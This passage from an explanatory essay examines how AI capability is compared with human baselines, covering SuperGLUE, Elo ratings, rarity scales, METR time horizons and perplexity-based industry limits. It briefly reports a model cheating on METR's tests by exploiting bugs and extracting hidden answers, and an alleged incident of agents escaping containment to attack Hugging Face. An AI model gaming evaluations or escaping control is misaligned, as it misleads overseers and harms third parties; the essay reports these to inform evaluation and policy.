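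Their main example is SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks on which specialised systems outperformed people on six. They found problems with all three choices an evaluator makes.

Most participants were online workers. In one task, participants judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They weren't lexicographers and had no list of the word's senses. Reports often omitted the number of participants and their backgrounds.

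Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, but was unreported for some tasks. People and systems usually answered different numbers of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100, about 3% of the full test that the systems took. They got 89% right, and the best of the leading systems got 92.4%. With only 100 answers, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead could be due to chance.

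In most tasks, the researchers used a majority vote among several workers. For the word-meaning task, they averaged individual scores, which usually gives a lower human result, but people still scored higher, 80.0% to 77.7%.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A system that has picked up accidental patterns in the training data might gain a point here that a careful reader would lose.

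The systems in that study are long out of date, so its results aren't evidence about current models, but the problems have persisted. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 studies that included human baselines. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list the recurring faults that such reviews have found: small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

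Wei and colleagues provide a checklist recommending that evaluators decide which population they want to describe before recruiting, test enough people to detect a meaningful difference, and give people and models the same questions where possible. They also recommend reporting who took part, under what conditions, and how uncertain the results are.

### Choosing a population for a decision

The right population depends on the decision, so it isn't always the strongest people available. One test can also serve several decisions.

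A law firm that wants to know whether a model can do the work of its new lawyers should compare it with people who have passed the bar exam, preferably its own recruits. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between the model and going to court alone, so the model's percentile among lawyers matters less than whether it gives better help than a search engine. A company that coaches people who have failed the exam might find the February percentile most useful.

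In virology, a weaker human baseline can be more cautious than a stronger one. An official worried about biological weapons wants to know what novices can do only with a model's help. A model far behind the best virologist could still be dangerous if it brought thousands of novices up to the level of an average virologist, so a warning issued only after models had beaten every expert would come too late.

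On this view, no single baseline is correct. The main argument for using one anyway is that results from different tests are otherwise hard to compare. If an evaluator compares a model's reasoning with students' and its knowledge with professors', they can't tell from the two percentiles which ability is stronger. DeepMind's researchers avoid this by giving all their tests to one broad sample of adults.

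Romero and colleagues go further by comparing AI models with the whole world's population. No one can test everyone, so they start from published results, including those of the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They then ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, allowing for age, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school. On this common scale, current AI models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

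A shared scale of this kind is useful for comparing abilities, but much less useful to the law firm, because most people have never studied law. The scale also relies partly on estimates of how the world's population would perform. Romero and colleagues could check their estimates against real results for subgroups of the people tested, but not for the world as a whole.

A company that is free to choose the comparison population can pick whichever group makes its model look best. Naming the population before the test makes this harder. Publishing the full distribution of human scores helps even more, because readers can then calculate the percentile for the group they care about. Martínez could separate GPT-4's strong multiple-choice result from its weaker essays because the bar exam scored each part separately. Ten US jurisdictions switched in July 2026 to a new version of the exam that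 gives candidates only one combined score.

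## Measures that show how far an AI is beyond people

Once a system beats the best person in a comparison, its percentile can't rise any further, however carefully the evaluator chose the people. Measuring its lead requires a unit that stays meaningful above the best person's score. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such unit exists for AI capability as a whole, because one more point on a benchmark could be a trivial or a huge improvement. The measures in the table partly avoid this problem because each tracks something narrower than overall capability.

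| Measure | What a gap means | Above the best person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | A chance of winning | Works if there are strong enough opponents | Ratings from separate groups of players aren't comparable |
| Rarity level | How many fewer people could do the task | Ends where nobody succeeds | A much rarer feat may be only slightly harder |
| Time horizon | How much longer the task takes people | Needs tasks that people can finish, or whose length they can estimate | Depends on whose time counts and on the kind of task |
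| Direct effect | Money, errors, solved problems | Works until there is nothing left to gain | Depends on the setting as well as the system |
| Perplexity | Better or worse prediction of text | Works | Is a weak guide to other abilities |

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players. It converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

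E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A typical grandmaster has a rating of about 2,500 and a world champion about 2,800, while a leading program such as Stockfish has a rating of roughly 3,600 on computer-chess rating lists.

| Match | Gap | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster against champion | 300 | 15% |
| Champion against program | 800 | 1% |
| Grandmaster against program | 1,100 | 0.2% |

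The champion would score about one point in 100 games against the program, for example by drawing two and losing 98. Ratings are an interval scale, so we can also compare gaps. The program's lead over the champion is more than two and a half times the champion's lead over the grandmaster.

The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires this comparison. If the median professional has a rating of 2,500, the program needs 2,800 + 2 × 300 = 3,400 and passes easily. But the project means the median we would see if everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally. If that were 2,200, the bar would be 4,000 and the program would miss it, so even with a good scale, the result depends on which people are included in the median.

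The 800-point gap is also less certain than it looks. Ratings come only from games within a pool of players, and top programs play almost all their games against other programs. If the testers added 500 points to every program's rating, the predicted results of games between programs would stay the same, but the programs would seem much further ahead of people.

A match against the champion would narrow down the size of the gap only slowly. If the champion loses all 100 games, then by the formula for clean sweeps, and ignoring draws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the champion's chance of winning a game is below 3%, which makes the gap at least 600 points. A thousand straight losses would raise this minimum to about 1,000 points. Each further 400 points takes ten times as many games.

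Testers can instead measure large gaps in steps. A program that scores 75% against the champion is about 190 Elo points ahead, and a second program that scores 75% against the first is about 190 points further ahead. Repeating this can extend ratings far beyond the best person. But adding up the steps assumes that a program that beats another program would also beat people by the predicted margin, and the winner may just be good at exploiting that one opponent. Draws also compress the ratings at the top. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect program couldn't get far above one that almost never makes a losing mistake.

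An Elo gap measures only the chance of winning. Over 40 moves, a slight advantage in the average move can add up to an almost certain win, so a huge rating gap doesn't require much better moves.

### Rarity scales

Romero and colleagues, who compare AI models with the world's population, define a task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where *p* is the share of people who would succeed and *B* is the base of the scale. At level L, one person in B^L succeeds. If *B* is 10, that is one in 100 at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5.

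They estimate *B* separately for each kind of ability:

1. A language model rates every test question on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention or knowledge, using a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5.
2. For each kind, the researchers keep the questions where no other demand is higher.
3. Language models estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.
4. The researchers convert these shares into levels with a base of 10, average them at each rubric level, and fit a straight line. If its slope is *m*, then *B* is 10^*m*.

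If the share of people who succeed falls to a tenth with each step of the rubric, the slope is 1 and *B* is 10. The estimates of *B* are about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. About one person in 34 million could therefore do a level-5 task if the difficulty is volume, compared with one in 3,500 if it is knowledge. An AI model at level 5 on both would be much further beyond most people in volume than in knowledge.

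For comprehension and spatial reasoning, *B* is close to 1, so success is hardly any rarer at higher rubric levels. For social cognition the slope is negative, which implies that more people should succeed at the questions with higher ratings. Romero and colleagues attribute this to too few questions at the upper levels.

The language models' estimates are much more accurate for some tests than for others. Romero and colleagues checked them by giving the models one subgroup's success rates and asking them to estimate the rates for all participants. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On the international school test TIMSS, it was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the ranking of questions less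 accurate.

The scale also cannot measure anything beyond human reach. If nobody can do a task, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level. The highest measurable level is for a task that only one person among 8 billion can do, which is 9.9 with a base of 10, 14 with the base for knowledge and 6.6 with the base for volume. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a proof that the best mathematician would have found with another year of work from one that the whole profession would fail to find for a century. In practice the scale stops well below these levels, because school tests contain few questions that only one person in a million could answer.

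### How long a task takes people

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes.

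METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI system's time horizon. METR pays people to do a set of software tasks as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the AI system's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

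The scale therefore depends on the people METR hires. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they don't know the project they are working on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. It thinks its times are probably too long for experts who do such work every day.

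A heavy tail among programmers would make hours of human work harder to interpret as a unit. If the best programmer works ten times as fast as METR's contractors, an AI system with a 40-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take that programmer four hours. Leaving out failed attempts can instead make tasks seem easier than they are, since a task that most of the contractors fail can still look short if the few who succeed are quick.

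The latest values come from a 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

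These long horizons are less certain than the earlier, shorter ones. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. By May, it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these are estimates. Errors in human times can inflate the results. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for them might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% cut.

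Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

The results also apply mainly to tasks with a checkable answer. For the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use. Faisal reports that none was good enough, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close. He cites the writer Ramez Naam, who used data from AI companies to estimate horizons for real work at an 80% success rate. Naam got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long for Google and 41 times as long for OpenAI.

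A system with a time horizon of a week fails at half the tasks that take people a week. The people who set the scale finished those tasks, so the horizon doesn't show that the system is ahead of them. To show a lead, an evaluator would have to give people and the system the same tasks and compare their success rates. The scale can extend beyond one person's working life, to tasks that would take a team decades, but evaluators would have to guess how long those tasks take. It can't include tasks that no number of people could ever finish, because they have no human completion time.

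### Money raised, errors avoided, problems solved

Direct effects are measured in units that anyone can understand. When Claude raised about three times as much per conversation as professional fundraisers, a charity could see immediately what the gap was worth. The measure also works beyond the level of the best person, since a system can raise more than anyone ever has.

Some effects do have a ceiling. In the donation experiment nobody could give more than £1, and a proofreader can't find more errors than a text contains. If the best person and an AI system both find nearly all of them, the evaluator has to use harder texts or count the errors each one misses in a million words.

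Unsolved problems have no such ceiling, but simply counting how many an AI solves gives a famous old problem the same weight as one that hardly anyone has tried.

A system's effects can also be smaller than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

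That result, like any direct effect, depends partly on the setting. Another employer might have accepted the same work, and the same system might have raised less money for another charity.

### Perplexity as a basis for limits

In November 2026, the choice of measure became part of a dispute about how fast AI companies should advance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

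Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If q₁, q₂, …, q_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss".

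OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The next table adds two values from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and converts all the values, assuming natural logarithms.

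| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 41% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and models that solve open problems in mathematics. The unit is clear, but it doesn't measure how much more the later models can do.

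Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the faster rate continued, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. He didn't name a first limit. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he sees the matter as urgent partly because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves.

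Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as a measure. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier.

### Different tokens and different texts

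One objection is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token.

Suppose two models each have a total loss of 800 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.62. The second model would seem to have passed Pachocki's next window while the first was still far from it. Both companies could easily correct this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead. Several OpenAI employees likewise said that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard and that the essay wasn't a specific proposal.

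Differences between test texts are harder to correct. Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own private code, and one company's code may be more predictable than the other's. A shared text would solve this only as long as no company trained on it.

Even OpenAI's series may not be consistent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't allow for OpenAI's change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Ord also pointed out that newer models train more on code, which would lower their perplexity especially on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests that this may not matter much, since its perplexity results for web text,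 code and miscellaneous data agreed closely.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss "an excellent research tool" and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that loss could support a limit by itself.

His main reason is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan used. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses the same data to show that o3 also has about the same loss but scores 149.

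Kaplan expects that companies forced to limit pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". He also considers the measure easy to game. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter zero probability.

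Ivanov also estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He used 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall, or about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if companies put all their effort into improvements the cap didn't restrict.

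These objections apply to using perplexity alone, which Pachocki didn't propose, but they do mean that his proposal would have to rely heavily on its "other measurements."

### Where people are on the perplexity scale

OpenAI's curve has no point for human performance, so it can't show how far a model is beyond people. Adding one is difficult because people can't assign a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers have to estimate human perplexity indirectly.

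In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text letter by letter. From their guesses, he estimated that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information when the reader knows the preceding 100 letters. OpenAI's 0.76 nats per token is about 1.1 bits per token, or perhaps 0.3 bits per character. Lower figures mean better prediction, but these two aren't comparable because OpenAI's is for computer code, which is repetitive and much easier to predict than prose.

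*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compares people and language models more directly, using the same kind of text for both. People were consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, one of the smallest versions of GPT-3, both at guessing the next token and in estimated perplexity.

AI passed people at next-token prediction years before ChatGPT, with a model that was far worse than people at almost everything else. An AI can therefore exceed human ability at prediction while being far below it in law, mathematics or fundraising. People also have little reason to practise guessing the next token, so their results may understate how well they could learn to do it.

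*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have lower perplexity than another model and still be less accurate. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. The first gives the right option a 60% chance on nine questions and 40% on one, so it ranks the right option first nine times. The second gives it 95% on eight questions and 45% on two, so it ranks the right option first eight times. The second model is less accurate but has the lower log-perplexity, 0.20 compared with 0.55.

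This matters more for Altman and Brockman's proposal than for Pachocki's. A rule such as "stop at 0.70 until monitoring improves" needs a consistent scale but no human reference point. A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability needs both, and perplexity provides at best a consistent scale. Companies could set such a limit for particular tasks, such as by requiring safeguards before a system solves security problems that the best human team can't, but they would have to choose the tasks and recruit the team.

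### Cost, speed and number of copies

An AI system can be worse than the best person at a task and still have larger effects, because it is cheaper, works faster and can run as many copies. A limit on how far AI may exceed the best person does not account for these advantages.

Suppose the best human fundraiser raises £50 per conversation and has 2,000 conversations a year, for a total of £100,000. An AI system raises £5 per conversation but has 200,000 conversations a year, for a total of £1 million. If conversations with the system cost almost nothing, a charity would do better with it, even though it raises far less per conversation.

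Many attempts can also make up for a low success rate when someone can check the results. A system with a 2% chance of solving a problem per attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. An expert with a 50% chance per attempt and time for only one would be less likely to solve it.

The number of attempts matters most where success depends heavily on luck. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists' careers, a paper's impact is the scientist's *Q*, a factor that stays constant over a career, multiplied by luck. A system whose *Q* is a third of a leading physicist's would typically need to write about 4,400 papers to match the best of the physicist's 100. No person could write that many, but a system with many copies might, and this could be a feasible way to match the physicist provided that someone could find the one excellent paper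 among thousands.

One good reply to this argument is that opportunities can be scarce. If only 2,000 donors are willing to talk, the human fundraiser raises £100,000 and the system raises £10,000. In such a market, the best performer is worth far more than any number of weaker ones.

Copies also share the same weaknesses. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help only with the last group. A hundred people with the same average success rate would probably fail at different tasks, so together they would solve more.

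Some work can't be divided among many solvers. In debugging a complex system, for example, each repair reveals the next problem, so more copies of an AI would help little, though a faster AI would still help. By contrast, METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand solvers could share them.

The argument from numbers is strongest for work that is plentiful, easy to check and easy to divide, and weak for a single hard problem that every copy fails to solve. Cyberattacks are often the first kind of work, because an attacker can try many targets and needs only one to be vulnerable. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that in July hundreds of its agents escaped containment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for more than two days. If the allegation is correct, the agents'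 number and persistence may have mattered more than whether any of them was better than the best human hacker.

This is a reason to limit how many copies of a model can run as well as how capable it can be. If the only limit were on perplexity, a company that stopped at 0.70 could still run a million copies of its model. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls limits on model capabilities a bad way to slow AI development and prefers caps on computing power. Such caps would restrict both the size of the models companies can train and the number of copies they can run.
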